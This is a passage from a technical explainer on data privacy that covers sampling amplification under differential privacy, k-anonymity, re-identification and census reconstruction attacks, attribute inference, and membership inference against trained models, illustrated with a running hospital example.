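Sampling multiplies a small ε by roughly p, but it reduces a large ε by only about ln(1/p), or 4.6 for a 1% sample. Publishing raw records satisfies differential privacy with a finite ε only if δ = 1. For ε = 0 and δ = 1, the formula gives ε = 0 and δ = p after sampling, the same result as before.

The hospital gives up accuracy to get an ε of 0.017. Suppose 5% of its patients have the disease and it wants to publish that share at ε = 0.1. If it adds noise to the figure for all 10,000 patients, the typical error is about 0.14 percentage points. If it uses a secret 1% sample, it can add much weaker noise, at ε = 2.44, and still achieve 0.1 overall. The typical error is then about 2.3 points, mainly because 100 patients are too few to estimate the share well. Steinke values subsampling chiefly because it makes private computations faster. It loses almost no accuracy only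 if ε is so small that the privacy noise outweighs the sampling error. DP-SGD gets the privacy benefit of subsampling by training on a new random batch of records at every step.

### How amplification fails

Amplification depends on the attacker not knowing who is in the sample, and a hospital that publishes the sampled records gives up that secrecy entirely. Even if the hospital doesn't publish them, a patient may tell a colleague that her record was drawn, and the output can then shift his odds by the full factor of e^ε. Steinke notes that no amplification remains in this case when δ is zero. Drechsler and Bailie give the same warning for surveys, where an agency would probably struggle to keep the sample secret from the families of the people it interviews.

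The output can also reveal the sample. In *Controlling Privacy Loss in Survey Sampling*, Bun, Drechsler and colleagues (2020) studied cluster sampling, which draws whole groups of people instead of individuals. Suppose the hospital has two clinics, picks one by tossing a coin, and publishes the number of patients there with enough noise for ε = 1. If the clinics are the same size, the coin toss lowers ε to 0.62. If one clinic has ten more patients than the other, the published number makes it easy to guess which one the hospital picked, and ε for patients of the smaller clinic is almost 1.

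Sampling can even weaken the guarantee if it depends on the data. Suppose the hospital draws 2,000 records if more than 500 patients have the disease and 1,000 records otherwise, then publishes the sample size with noise at ε = 1. One more case can change the size by 1,000, while the noise typically changes the published figure by one or two. Anyone can then tell whether the hospital had 500 cases or 501. Bun and colleagues prove that this kind of sampling can weaken the guarantee by multiplying ε by the largest change one person can make to the sample size, which is 1,000 in this example.

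No hospital is likely to use such a crude rule, but common survey designs have the same flaw in a milder form. An agency that samples every region in proportion to its population has to round to whole people, and one new resident can tip the rounding in many regions at once. Drechsler and Bailie report that a small adjustment to this design restores the amplification. Other designs do worse:

- Taking more people from groups whose answers vary more will probably weaken the guarantee, because the agency has to look at the data to set the group sizes.
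- Taking every hundredth name from a list helps only if the order of the list is truly random.
- Drawing whole clusters gives almost no amplification unless the clusters are very small and ε is low.

Large surveys often combine several of these steps. Drechsler and Bailie expect amplification only from the stage that selects individual people or households, so an agency that applies the formula to its overall sampling rate would usually overstate the privacy gain.

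Selection can still take a patient's own values into account. In *Personalized Privacy Amplification via Importance Sampling*, Fay, Mair and Sjölund (2023) give informative records a higher chance of selection, provided that the hospital fixes the rule before seeing the data, draws each patient independently, and bases each patient's chance only on her own record. Many coreset rules don't meet these conditions because they compare records with one another or train a model on all of them first. A later section covers what such choices reveal about the patients left out.

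Even when a rule passes the test, the standard formula has to use the highest sampling probability of any patient. If the hospital samples most patients at 1% and patients with unusual records at 50%, it can claim only the amplification for a 50% sampling rate.

Fay and colleagues calculate a separate ε for each person, including the effect of the weight each sampled record receives to make up for the records left out. A patient drawn with probability 1% usually counts as 100 people in the final estimate, so her influence on it is 100 times as large. Suppose a procedure gives her an ε of 0.1 when the hospital uses every record. With a 10% chance of selection and a weight of 10, her ε is 1 before amplification and 0.159 after it. With a 1% chance and a weight of 100, her ε is 10 before amplification and 5.4 after it, so she has less privacy even though she is sampled less often. Fay and colleagues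 conclude, as Steinke does, that the main use of subsampling is to save computation.

### Combining a sample with k-anonymity

One way to publish something close to individual records from a random sample with a meaningful privacy guarantee is k-anonymity, which requires every published record to match at least k − 1 others on the attributes that could identify someone. The idea came out of a case in Massachusetts, where the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney matched records of medical visits that had no names to a voter list and found the record of the state's governor, William Weld.

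Li and colleagues list several weaknesses of k-anonymity. A publisher can't know which attributes an attacker will have, so Li and colleagues treat every attribute as identifying. Even then, a publisher could satisfy k-anonymity by copying a few real records k times. Many algorithms also look at the data to decide how to coarsen it, so the coarsened values can reveal information about individuals. Suppose a file contains 20 identical records with a net worth of $900,000 to $35 million, and only one person in town has more than $10 million. That person is clearly in the file and is worth $35 million, despite the 19 matching records.

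Their "safe" version fixes the coarsening in advance (for example, ten-year age bands and regions in place of postcodes), then deletes every record whose coarsened form appears fewer than k times. This alone fails differential privacy for any δ below 1, because someone who knows all the other patients can count the matching records and see whether there is one more than those patients account for. If the hospital first draws a random sample, the count becomes uncertain and that attack stops working.

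The argument is a comparison of two probabilities. Suppose n patients share the same coarsened record, and the published file shows that the hospital drew j of them. This outcome is

n(1 − p)/(n − j)

times as likely with n patients in the group as with n − 1. Take a group of 100 patients and p = 20%. If the file shows 20 of them, the ratio is exactly 1 and the attacker learns nothing about whether the hundredth patient exists. If it shows 30, the ratio is 1.14. To push it past e, the limit for ε = 1, the draw would have to include more than 70 of the 100. In a very small group, a lopsided draw could easily happen by chance, but the file leaves out any group with fewer than k records.

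For k = 20 and p = 20%, Li and colleagues calculate a δ of about six in a billion at ε = 1, compared with 0.2 for the raw sample. Lowering ε to 0.25 raises δ to 0.002, which is too high for the hospital.

Each published patient needs 19 exact matches on all attributes within a sample of about 2,000. Twenty yes-or-no attributes allow more than a million combinations, so the hospital would have to drop or merge most of what it holds. The result would essentially be a table of counts without the small cells. Li and colleagues accept that a fixed coarsening will often be of little use, and they also let the hospital use a differentially private procedure to choose one from the data. The procedure's ε then adds to the total.

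The guarantee also covers only one use of each sample. Li and colleagues construct a release that shows only whether two yes-or-no questions about the sample have the same answer. The first is whether it has more men than women, and the second is whether it includes a certain patient. By itself, this release is useless to an attacker who doesn't know whether men outnumber women. But if the hospital also publishes the share of men in the same sample, even with noise, the attacker can work out the first answer and then whether the patient is included.

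Drawing a new sample for every release avoids this problem, and the ε values add up as usual. With 50 fresh samples of 20%, each used at ε = 0.02, the total is 1, even though almost every patient's record goes into at least one sample. The protection comes from uncertainty about who is in each sample, which the hospital can create without discarding anyone's data.

### Could the match be someone else?

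The proof that δ = p treats a published record as fully exposed. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) reports that some researchers and companies dispute this. They argue that an attacker who finds a matching record in a sample can't know whether it belongs to the target or to a similar person whom the publisher happened to draw instead, so everyone in the file could plausibly deny that a record is theirs.

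Rocher and colleagues give the example of an insurer that publishes the records of 1,000 of its 100,000 Californian customers. An employer finds exactly one record that matches a male employee's sex, date of birth, postcode and breast cancer diagnosis, and the record also describes a failed treatment. The insurer replies that the record could belong to any of its 99,000 other customers.

The strength of this reply depends on how many customers fit the description. Suppose that K of them do, including the employee, and that exactly one of the K is in the sample. A random draw is equally likely to have picked any of them, so the match is right with probability 1/K, whatever the sampling rate. If 20 customers fit, there is only a 5% chance that the record is the employee's, but if he is the only one, it is certainly his, even in a 1% sample. K is likely to be very small here, because very few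 men in one postcode share both a birthday and a diagnosis of breast cancer.

The argument is partly right, because a record that is unique in a sample may have many lookalikes in the population. Researchers who count unique records in a sample therefore overstate the risk. Two large releases provide some evidence of how often matches are correct.

### Film ratings and medical bills

Netflix published the ratings of about 500,000 subscribers, without their names, for the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve its film recommendations. Rocher and colleagues say the sample covered less than a tenth of Netflix's users. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) puts it at an eighth of the subscribers Netflix had at the end of 2005.

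Narayanan and Shmatikov assumed an attacker who knows a few of a Netflix subscriber's ratings and roughly when she gave them. Their method scores every published record by how well it fits those ratings. If no record fits well enough, the attacker concludes that the subscriber isn't in the file, as can happen when the file is only a sample. Two to eight ratings were enough to identify a subscriber's record, even with dates up to 14 days out and some of the information wrong. The researchers used ratings posted publicly on the Internet Movie Database to find the Netflix records of known users and learn their apparent political preferences.

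Deniability fails here because subscribers' film histories differ so much. For the vast majority of subscribers, no other record among the 500,000 was similar. Narayanan and Shmatikov conclude that a unique match is very probably correct, even though the file left out most subscribers.

The evidence from medical records is more mixed. In 2016 the Australian government published the medical and pharmaceutical bills of 10% of the population, about 2.9 million people, covering 30 years. It had removed some rare events and shifted all dates by up to two weeks. Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2017), in *Health Data in an Open World*, collected facts about public figures, such as their children's birthdays or the date of an operation reported in the news, and searched the file for them. Of 43 searches, seven found exactly one record. The researchers think three or four of these records belonged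 to the right person. With data on the whole population, they would have expected perhaps 30 or 40 very confident identifications.

One match that had looked convincing was wrong. A politician had been diagnosed with tuberculosis, and the file contained one man of the right age with a test at the right time. The researchers had expected at most one such test in his state and age group, but national billing statistics showed four. The politician could truthfully have denied that the record was his, but that would not have helped him much if someone had published a stranger's medical history under his name.

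The same statistics can also confirm a match. Culnane and colleagues found 4,919 cases in which a record in the sample matched a bill that was the only one of its kind for its month, state and age range. Anyone who knew that such a patient had had the treatment could be certain of the match. The researchers call the sampling "a huge gain" for the 90% of people left out and of little benefit to the 10% included, as one would expect from the proof that δ = p. Australia's privacy regulator nevertheless held that the patients were not reasonably identifiable, according to *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019).

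### Estimating whether a match is right

Culnane and colleagues needed national statistics to check their matches. Rocher and colleagues showed in 2019 that an attacker can often do without them and estimate the chance of a correct match from the sample itself. Let q be the probability that a randomly chosen person has the same known attributes as the target, and n the size of the population. The chance that the target is unique in the population is

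(1 − q)^(n − 1),

and the chance that a match is correct, allowing for lookalikes, is

(1 − (1 − q)^n)/(nq).

In a town of 100,000 people, a description that fits one person in 100,000 on average gives a 37% chance that the target is unique and a 63% chance that a match is correct. If the attacker learns one more attribute, unrelated to the others and with ten equally common values, the chances rise to 90% and 95%. These probabilities don't depend on the sampling rate. A smaller sample only makes it harder to estimate q, the share of people who fit the description.

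For most descriptions, q is too small to estimate by counting, since the sample contains one matching record or none. Rocher and colleagues instead estimate how common each value of each attribute is and how strongly each pair of attributes is correlated. A model called a Gaussian copula combines these estimates into a probability for any description, including ones that never occur in the sample. The hospital's 20 attributes would require 190 pairwise estimates, and a few hundred records can be enough to make them usable.

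The method was tested on 210 populations built from census and survey data. With a 1% sample, its estimate of the share of unique people was off by about four percentage points on average. It also distinguished unique individuals from others well, with an AUC between 0.84 and 0.97. Among people whose estimated probability of being unique was above 95%, 6.67% were not unique.

In the Massachusetts case, the model gives Sweeney's match with Governor Weld a 77% chance of being correct, based on his postcode, date of birth and sex. If the file had also listed his number of children, the chance would have been 99.8%. With 15 demographic attributes, 99.98% of people in Massachusetts would be unique. The paper's abstract applies that figure to all Americans.

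The 99.98% figure applies when an attacker knows all 15 attributes exactly and the file records them in the same way. Few attackers know that much about a stranger. The method also assumes that the sample represents the population. A hospital's patients don't represent their town, so an attacker would need census data or something similar to correct the estimates. But the 77% figure for three attributes is enough to undermine a general claim of deniability.

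Publishers can also reduce the risk. *De-identification Methods for Open Health Data* describes the preparation of insurance claims from 113,000 patients for another public contest, the Heritage Health Prize. After the organisers coarsened the data, a simulated attack could correctly identify 0.84% of the patients, and matching against voter lists would identify fewer than one person on average. These results show that low rates are possible with rich medical data, though 0.84% is still about 950 people, and that figure holds only for the simulated attack. *Measuring re-identification risk using a synthetic estimator to enable data sharing* offers publishers a similar test, which uses copulas to build an artificial population from the data and measures how often matches between a sample and that population are correct.

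### What happens in a larger population

Deniability could still hold if lookalikes become common in a large enough population. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, measure how fast this happens. Their model has one parameter for how much information the known attributes carry on average and another for how heavy the tail of unusual people is. It uses an attack's success rate in small groups to forecast the rate in larger ones.

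In one example, an attack correctly identifies 99% of people in a group of 100 and 80% in a group of 1,000, and is forecast to identify 21% in a group of 10,000. If a hospital published 100 of its 10,000 records and these figures applied, nearly every record would look unique in the file, but most matches would be wrong, so most patients could plausibly deny that a matching record was theirs.

People are much easier to identify in other kinds of data. The model predicts that one facial recognition system would pick the right person from a single photograph 62% of the time, even among all 7.5 billion people in the world. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, estimate that four known locations would single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million.

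Rocher and colleagues tested the scaling law on 476 success curves. When they forecast results for populations ten times larger, the typical error was about five percentage points for attacks that match fixed attributes exactly, and about ten for machine learning attacks on data such as faces or writing style. When they forecast from a sample of one in a thousand, the errors grew to between 23 and 33 points, which is too large to rely on when deciding whether to publish.

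They also warn that a low average success rate does not make a release safe. As with the averages that Carlini and colleagues criticise, a rate of 5% among the hospital's 10,000 patients could mean that an attacker can identify 500 of them with certainty.

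## How removed or hidden attributes are recovered

Deleting or coarsening an attribute in a record hides its value only if nobody can infer it from what remains. To infer it, an attacker needs ordinary statistics and some data about other people. Ganesh and colleagues used this method to fill the gaps in their minimised datasets.

### From known values to a hidden one

In attribute inference, the attacker first obtains complete records of other people, perhaps from a survey or an earlier release, and learns from them how the attributes go together. He then takes what he knows about his target and picks the hidden value that is most probable given the known ones. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, write his choice as the value t that maximises

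Pr[t | v],

where v stands for the attributes he knows. Survey researchers call the same calculation imputation, and have studied it since the 1970s as a way to fill in missing answers.

Suppose the hospital publishes its records without the disease column but leaves in age, sex and medication. An attacker has 1,000 complete records from another hospital. Fifty of them describe women in their sixties who take a certain drug, and 45 of these women have the disease. He concludes that a woman in the published file with the same age, sex and medication has about a 90% chance of having the disease. If too few records match exactly, he can train a model to estimate the probability from similar ones.

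### Two correlated attributes

For attributes that follow a joint normal distribution, the familiar bell curve in several dimensions, the calculation has an exact formula. Tran and Fioretto (2023), in *Data Minimization at Inference Time*, give it for any number of attributes. With one known attribute X, one hidden attribute Y and a correlation of ρ between them, it becomes

expected Y = μ_Y + ρ × (σ_Y/σ_X) × (x − μ_X)

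remaining variance of Y = (1 − ρ²) × σ_Y².

Here x is the known value, μ is an attribute's average and σ is its standard deviation. If the correlation ρ is 0.9, ρ² is 0.81, so knowing X removes 81% of the variance of Y.

Suppose two blood tests each have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, with a correlation of 0.9 between them. A hospital deletes the second test from its data and publishes the first. For a patient who scored 130 on the first test, the expected score on the second is 127, with a standard deviation of 6.5 instead of 15. If a score above 110 on the second test calls for treatment, seeing her first score raises an attacker's estimate of the probability that she needs treatment from 25% to more than 99%.

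Knowing an attribute that has a correlation of 0.5 with the hidden one removes only 25% of the hidden attribute's variance, and a correlation of 0.1 removes 1%. But four attributes that are uncorrelated with one another, each with a correlation of 0.45 with the hidden one, together remove 81%. A hospital that checks attributes one pair at a time would miss this combined effect.

Tran and Fioretto use the formula to minimise data. Their method collects one attribute at a time from a person and stops when the model's decision is certain enough. They find that some people could disclose as little as 10% of their information with no loss of accuracy. In their example, a lender approves a loan if job − 0.5 × location + 0.5 × income is at least zero, with every attribute scaled from −1 to 1. An applicant with a job score of 1 gets the loan whatever the other two values are, so her income stays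 hidden. But if the method skips an attribute because earlier answers already predict it, the lender can predict it too, so the applicant has kept little private.

### Personal traits in film ratings

A company can also reveal an attribute that it never collected. *RAID* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happens in recommender systems. The attacker gathers the profiles of users who have made an attribute public, trains a classifier to predict the attribute from the profile, and runs it on everyone else. Earlier researchers predicted users' gender from their film ratings with logistic regression, and later ones did better with neural networks. The same approach works on the pages people like on social media. One team inferred people's locations from the total power consumption of their phones.

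The recommender itself can leak these traits. It turns each user's history into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and users with similar tastes get similar embeddings. Tastes vary with gender and political views, so the embeddings do too, even if the training data has no column for either.

Feng and colleagues find weaknesses in the existing defences. Adding noise to a finished model's embeddings makes its recommendations worse. So does attribute unlearning, which moves the embeddings of different groups closer together after training without using the original ratings. Adversarial training, which means training the recommender against a simulated attacker, is often unstable.

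Feng and colleagues' own defence, RAID, works during training. It pulls the embeddings of, say, men and women towards a common distribution while trying to preserve the quality of the recommendations. If the two distributions were identical, no classifier could do better than guessing, but training only brings them closer together, so users have no guarantee. They report that RAID outperforms existing methods on four datasets. Each trait needs its own training objective, so RAID doesn't protect traits the designers didn't think of. The company also still holds the ratings, and an attacker who steals them can infer the same traits.

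### Coarsened attributes

In a 2023 paper, Staab and colleagues tested attribute inference on coarsened data. One task was to predict employment from 16 attributes in US census data. Their algorithm builds a decision tree whose splits help predict employment but reveal little about personal attributes, then uses the splits to merge values. It reduced 196 possible values to 34, for instance by grouping everyone aged 20 to 63. Ten attributes, including race and ancestry, were each reduced to a single value, so an organisation would not need to collect them. The model's error rate rose by only one percentage point.

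An attacker who tried to recover the original values from the coarsened records was wrong 23% of the time, compared with 27.5% for always guessing the most common value. The records therefore improved the attacker's accuracy by only 4.5 percentage points. For sex, the attacker was wrong 48% of the time, which is close to random guessing. Coarsening also helped against an attacker who knew all of a person's other attributes exactly, but it helped less.

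Some people are easier to attack than these averages suggest. On another census dataset, the attacker's error rate fell considerably when Staab and colleagues counted only his most confident guesses. Rare combinations of coarse values also single people out. In one version with 33 values across all attributes, 44 of 223,531 people had a combination that nobody else shared. With 19 values, about 1,900 people shared even the rarest combination.

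Coarsening the same data twice in different ways weakens the protection. If the hospital publishes a patient's age as 40–49 one year and 45–54 the next, the patient must have been between 44 and 49 at the first release. In one test by Staab and colleagues, the attacker was wrong 47% of the time with one coarsened version and 48% with another, but 45% with both.

### Reconstruction from totals

Attackers can recover hidden values even if the hospital publishes no records. Suppose it publishes the number of cases of the disease in four overlapping groups of three patients:

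| Group | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ann, Bob, Cal | 1 |
| Ann, Bob, Dee | 2 |
| Ann, Cal, Dee | 1 |
| Bob, Cal, Dee | 2 |

Together, the rows reveal every patient's diagnosis, though no single row does. Each patient appears in three rows, so the counts add up to three times the number of cases. They add up to 6, so there are two cases. The first row leaves out Dee and has one case, so Dee has the disease. By the same reasoning, Bob has it too, and Ann and Cal don't.

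Small errors in the totals do not prevent this, as Dinur and Nissim proved in 2003. Suppose the hospital answers every possible question of the form "how many of these patients have the disease?" with an error of at most E. The attacker looks for any list of diagnoses that fits every answer to within E. At least one exists, because the true list fits. Suppose his list wrongly gives the disease to k patients. Among those patients, his list has k cases and the true list has none. Both counts are within E of the hospital's answer for that group, so k is at most 2E. The same argument shows that he misses at most 2E real cases, so his list is wrong for at most 4E patients.

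With errors of up to 10, he would misjudge at most 40 of the hospital's 10,000 patients. If 5% of the patients have the disease, he would misjudge 500 by always guessing "no".

This version of the attack needs an impossibly large number of questions. But Dinur and Nissim showed that a manageable number of random questions can also recover nearly all the diagnoses if the errors in the answers are well below the square root of the number of records, which is 100 for the hospital. To answer many such questions safely, a hospital therefore has to accept substantial errors in its answers.

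### The 2010 US census

The census attack by Abowd and colleagues was the first time a national statistical agency showed that such a reconstruction is feasible at scale. Their simplest example is a census block in Yankton, South Dakota, with one resident. One table gives the resident's race, another sex and age group, and a third ethnicity. Together they describe a non-Hispanic White man aged 25 to 29, though no single table contains all of these attributes.

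For larger blocks, the team wrote every published count as an equation about the unknown records and had a computer search for whole-number solutions. In an Alabama block with 16 residents, only one set of records fits the tables. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, report that better algorithms and hardware have made leading solvers for such searches between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s.

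Muralidhar (2022) objected in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, so any one of them proves little. Abowd and colleagues responded by computing how much any two solutions for a block could differ. They verified that solutions could not differ at all in 70% of blocks. Nationwide, at most 20.1% of the reconstructed records could differ from the file behind the tables. The uncertainty shrinks as the Bureau publishes more. Adding two tables to the other 32 raised the number of people in blocks with only one solution from 83 million to 97 million.

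### How much of the census result was chance

Other critics argued that the attack did little better than guessing. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (2022) describes a simulation by Ruggles and Van Riper, who filled imaginary blocks with random people. On average, 41% of the records matched on all five attributes, compared with 45% for the Bureau's attack.

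National averages support the critics. Abowd and colleagues gave an attacker each person's correct block, sex and age, then tested how accurately the attacker could infer race and ethnicity. The table compares that accuracy with the accuracy of two kinds of guessing. The last column covers people who are the only one of their sex and age group in their block, whose race and ethnicity differ from the most common in the block, and whose block has only one possible reconstruction.

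| Method | Accuracy, everyone | Accuracy, most exposed people |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 77.9% | 95.2% |
| Guessing the block's most common answer | 76.6% | 2.5% |
| Guessing in proportion to the block's population | 66.3% | 20.2% |

Most people share their neighbours' race and ethnicity, so guessing the most common answer usually works. In a block with nine White residents and one Asian resident, guessing "White" is right for 90% of people but wrong for the Asian resident. Chance can explain the similar national averages but not the 95% figure.

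The attack gave an answer for only 2.4 million of the 3.4 million most exposed people, and 2.3 million of those answers were right. An attacker who relied on commercial data from 2010 would have reached far fewer people, because only 37% of those records had the right block, sex and age group. That attacker would still have been right about 95% of the most exposed people they could match.

Another objection is that the Bureau swapped some households between areas before making the tables. *Escalation of Commitment* (2024) points out that the tables contain only the swapped data and concludes that vulnerable individuals remain protected. But Abowd and colleagues checked the attacker's answers against people's original, unswapped responses, so the 95% already accounts for swapping. They did not try to undo the swaps in their attack, as *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure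 Risk Assessment* (2023) notes in its reply to the critics.

*Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* (2022) presents a different attack, which ranks rebuilt records by how likely they are to be right. When the attack starts from public information about an area's population, it recovers more records than even the most detailed public statistics do alone.

### Noise in the census, and a ban on it

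The Census Bureau added noise to its 2020 census under differential privacy. Abowd and colleagues applied the new system to the 2010 data and repeated the attack. Accuracy for the most exposed people fell from 95% to about 22%, close to the 20% for proportional guessing. Swapping half of all households instead would have reduced it only to 78%.

The US Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that took effect in June, ended this approach. Under its main rules, reproduced in Desfontaines's *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis may no longer add noise to any statistical product. They must prefer coarsening and may withhold figures only as a last resort. The Association of Public Data Users reports in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance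 for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026) that the order has indefinitely delayed data from the American Community Survey, a large national survey.

Coarser tables give an attacker fewer equations to work with. But their totals can still be exact, so an attacker can combine them, and coarsening alone puts no limit on what the attacker can learn. Abowd told NPR (*A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, 2026) that coarsening is "guaranteed to reduce the level of detail drastically", and that most people who draw voting districts would probably find the result unusable.

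### What an attacker could infer without the person's record

Some inferences about a person would succeed even if she had never contributed data. If a study shows that smoking causes lung cancer, an insurer can raise a smoker's premium whether or not he took part in the study. Abowd and colleagues give a similar example from Lincoln County, West Virginia, where 96.7% of people identified as White alone in the 2020 census. Anyone can infer a resident's race with that confidence, and her own census form makes practically no difference. Abowd and colleagues argue that confidentiality rules should not try to prevent such inferences, because the purpose of statistics is to learn about populations.

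Jayaraman and Evans tested how much of the leakage reported from trained models is of this kind. They trained a model on the records of 50,000 Texas hospital patients to predict which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had. The attacker knew the other attributes of 10,000 of these patients and tried to pick out 100 who were Hispanic. About 28% of all patients were Hispanic, so random picks would be right about 28% of the time. The table shows how often the attacker's picks were right, by the number of complete records of other patients the attacker had.

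| Complete records of other patients | Imputation without the model | Imputation plus the model's answers | Imputation plus the model's internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

With 5,000 records, the attacker gained almost nothing from the model. Guessing from the model's confidence alone worked no better than picking at random. In three of the four tests Jayaraman and Evans ran, several attacks from earlier research did no better than always guessing the most common value.

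An attacker who had only 50 records but could inspect the model's internals doubled his success by finding the neurons that were most active for Hispanic patients and using them to classify the rest. The model had learned how ethnicity correlates with the other attributes, and he could extract that knowledge without gathering the data himself.

Jayaraman and Evans then removed the patients most vulnerable to this attack and retrained the model. On average, they removed about 39 patients, and 23 of these were still vulnerable even though the new model had never seen their records. Another 11 patients became vulnerable. Horizontal minimisation can't protect people from an inference that doesn't depend on their records.

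Jayaraman and Evans take this leakage seriously, even though it comes from general patterns rather than individual records. A correct guess about a patient's ethnicity or diagnosis can harm her whatever its source, and she can't prevent it by withholding her record. If the pattern is already public, releasing the model adds little harm. But a hospital that holds the only good data on a rare disease may give attackers a pattern they could not have found elsewhere, and it should count that as a harm of the release.

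### Measuring the part due to a person's own record

To separate the two kinds of leakage, the hospital can run the same attack on patients whose records it used to train the model and on similar patients whose records it didn't. The difference in success is the part due to people's own records. Jayaraman and Evans did this with a model trained under differential privacy at ε = 1. When the attacker had 5,000 records, the attack on the model's internals was right for 49% of its picks among patients in the training data and 48% among patients outside it, so people's own records accounted for about one percentage point. The model still helped an attacker with only 50 records, raising success to 46% from 24% with imputation alone.

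Even if the average difference is only one point, a few patients could be badly exposed. To measure one patient's exposure, the hospital has to compare releases made with and without her record. Abowd and colleagues could not do this for a whole country because they would have had to repeat the swapping, tabulation and attack for each person, so they used the two kinds of guessing instead. A hospital with a small model could retrain it many times with and without its most unusual patients.

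Differential privacy limits this difference for every patient. Let p_out be the probability that an attacker infers a patient's hidden value correctly when her record is left out, and p_in the probability when it is included. When δ is zero,

p_in ≤ e^ε × p_out and 1 − p_in ≥ e^−ε × (1 − p_out).

The first inequality has the same form as the cap on an attack's true-positive rate, and the second applies the guarantee to the attacker's failures. An inference that would succeed 62% of the time without her record can succeed at most 86% of the time with it at ε = 1, and at most 66% at ε = 0.1. Neither inequality limits p_out, so if other people's data allow a correct guess 90% of the time, differential privacy does not lower that figure.

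### When withholding an attribute hides more

Withholding an attribute entirely can sometimes prevent an inference that differential privacy would allow. Suppose a hospital wants to publish data that includes patients' HIV status. Under differential privacy, it could publish accurate figures on how HIV status varies with age, postcode and other illnesses. Anyone could use those figures to estimate the status of a particular patient, or of a neighbour who has never been to the hospital. If the hospital leaves HIV status out of everything it publishes, nobody can learn these patterns from its data.

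This works only if attackers can't learn the pattern elsewhere, or if the remaining attributes reveal little about the missing one. If the file lists a drug that doctors prescribe only for HIV, deleting the status column doesn't hide the status of patients who take it, so the hospital has to delete the drug as well. The hospital can test for such substitutes by trying to predict the deleted attribute from the others, but only with the data and methods it has at the time. If another hospital later publishes a study that links HIV to the remaining attributes, anyone can apply the results to the records already released.

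## What a model trained on reduced data reveals

The hospital can train its disease model on a reduced dataset and release only the model, not the records. Outsiders can still query the model, and its confidence in a patient's diagnosis can reveal whether her record was in the training data.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

An attacker who labels a record a member of the training data whenever the model's error on it is low can identify almost no members with certainty. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to differences in difficulty between records. A model predicts a typical patient's diagnosis correctly whether or not it was trained on her record, so a low error is weak evidence of membership. An unusual patient's diagnosis is hard to predict without her record, so even moderate confidence in the correct diagnosis suggests that the model was trained on it.

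Their likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, judges each record by its own standard. The attacker needs the patient's attributes, her true diagnosis and some similar data of his own. He then takes four steps:

1. He trains many comparison models on random selections of data, half of them with the patient's record and half without it.
2. He notes each model's confidence p in her true diagnosis and converts it to log(p/(1 − p)), because values on this scale roughly follow a bell curve.
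3. He fits one bell curve to the models trained with her record and another to the models trained without it.
4. He puts the same question to the hospital's model, and divides the height of the first curve at its answer by the height of the second.

If the ratio passes a threshold, he concludes that the hospital used her record.

Suppose the hospital's model is 93% confident in the true diagnoses of two patients. The first has a rare combination of attributes, and the comparison models are typically 95% confident with her record and 60% without it. If both curves have a standard deviation of 0.8, a model trained on her record is about 37 times as likely to give the hospital's answer as a model trained without it. The second is an ordinary patient, and the comparison models are 95% confident with her record and 94% without it. The ratio for her is about 0.9, so the attacker learns almost nothing.

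At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 8.4% of the members in CIFAR-10, 27.6% in CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 categories instead of 10) and 1.4% in a collection of Wikipedia text. Carlini and colleagues used 256 comparison models, but the gains taper off beyond 64. An attacker can train all the models in advance, without any target's record, which lowers the true-positive rate by at most a fifth. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that, among attacks that use only a model's outputs, researchers still widely regard LiRA as the strongest at very low false-positive rates.

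LiRA works best on records that a model has memorised. Choi, Tople and colleagues (2023), in *Why Train More?*, use a memorisation score for each record:

Pr[correct label | trained with the record] − Pr[correct label | trained without it].

An attacker could guess that a patient was in the training data whenever the model diagnoses her correctly. His true-positive rate would be the model's accuracy on patients in the training data, and his false-positive rate would be its accuracy on other patients. The score is the first rate minus the second, so a high score means that this attack works. Differential privacy with ε = 1 and δ = 0 limits the score to 0.46.

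In tests on image collections, Choi and colleagues needed fewer than 20 comparison models to find every highly memorised record at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. They often needed more than 200 to do the same for random records. The highly memorised records came from a different source than the rest of the training data, so this result shows how exposed an extreme outlier can be, not how exposed a typical patient is.

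### Why a smaller training set can raise the risk

Cutting the training set from 10,000 records to 2,000 protects the 8,000 patients left out, apart from anything the selection itself reveals about them, which the next section covers. For the 2,000 who stay, the cut can make the attack easier by moving the two bell curves further apart. Suppose the hospital's budget allows the model to process 100,000 records during training, counting repeats. The model then processes each record 10 times with the full dataset and 50 times with the subset. Training also minimises the average error, and each record's share of that average rises from 1/10,000 to 1/2,000. A model trained without a given patient's record has fewer similar patients to learn from, so it predicts her less well.

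*Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) measured how often language models reproduce passages of their training text word for word. In a model with 117 million parameters, doubling the number of passes over the data roughly tripled the rate. If that pattern continued, five times as many passes would raise it about 13-fold.

There is less evidence on the effect of training set size. Dong, Zhao and Lyu (*Privacy for Free*, 2022) trained models on small random subsets of three image collections and tested whether an attacker could tell the kept images from the left-out ones. The table gives the attack's advantage, which is 0% for guessing and 100% for a perfect attack.

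| Share of images kept | Clothing (FashionMNIST) | CIFAR-10 | Faces (CelebA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17% | 83% | 77% |
| 1% | 21% | 93% | 84% |
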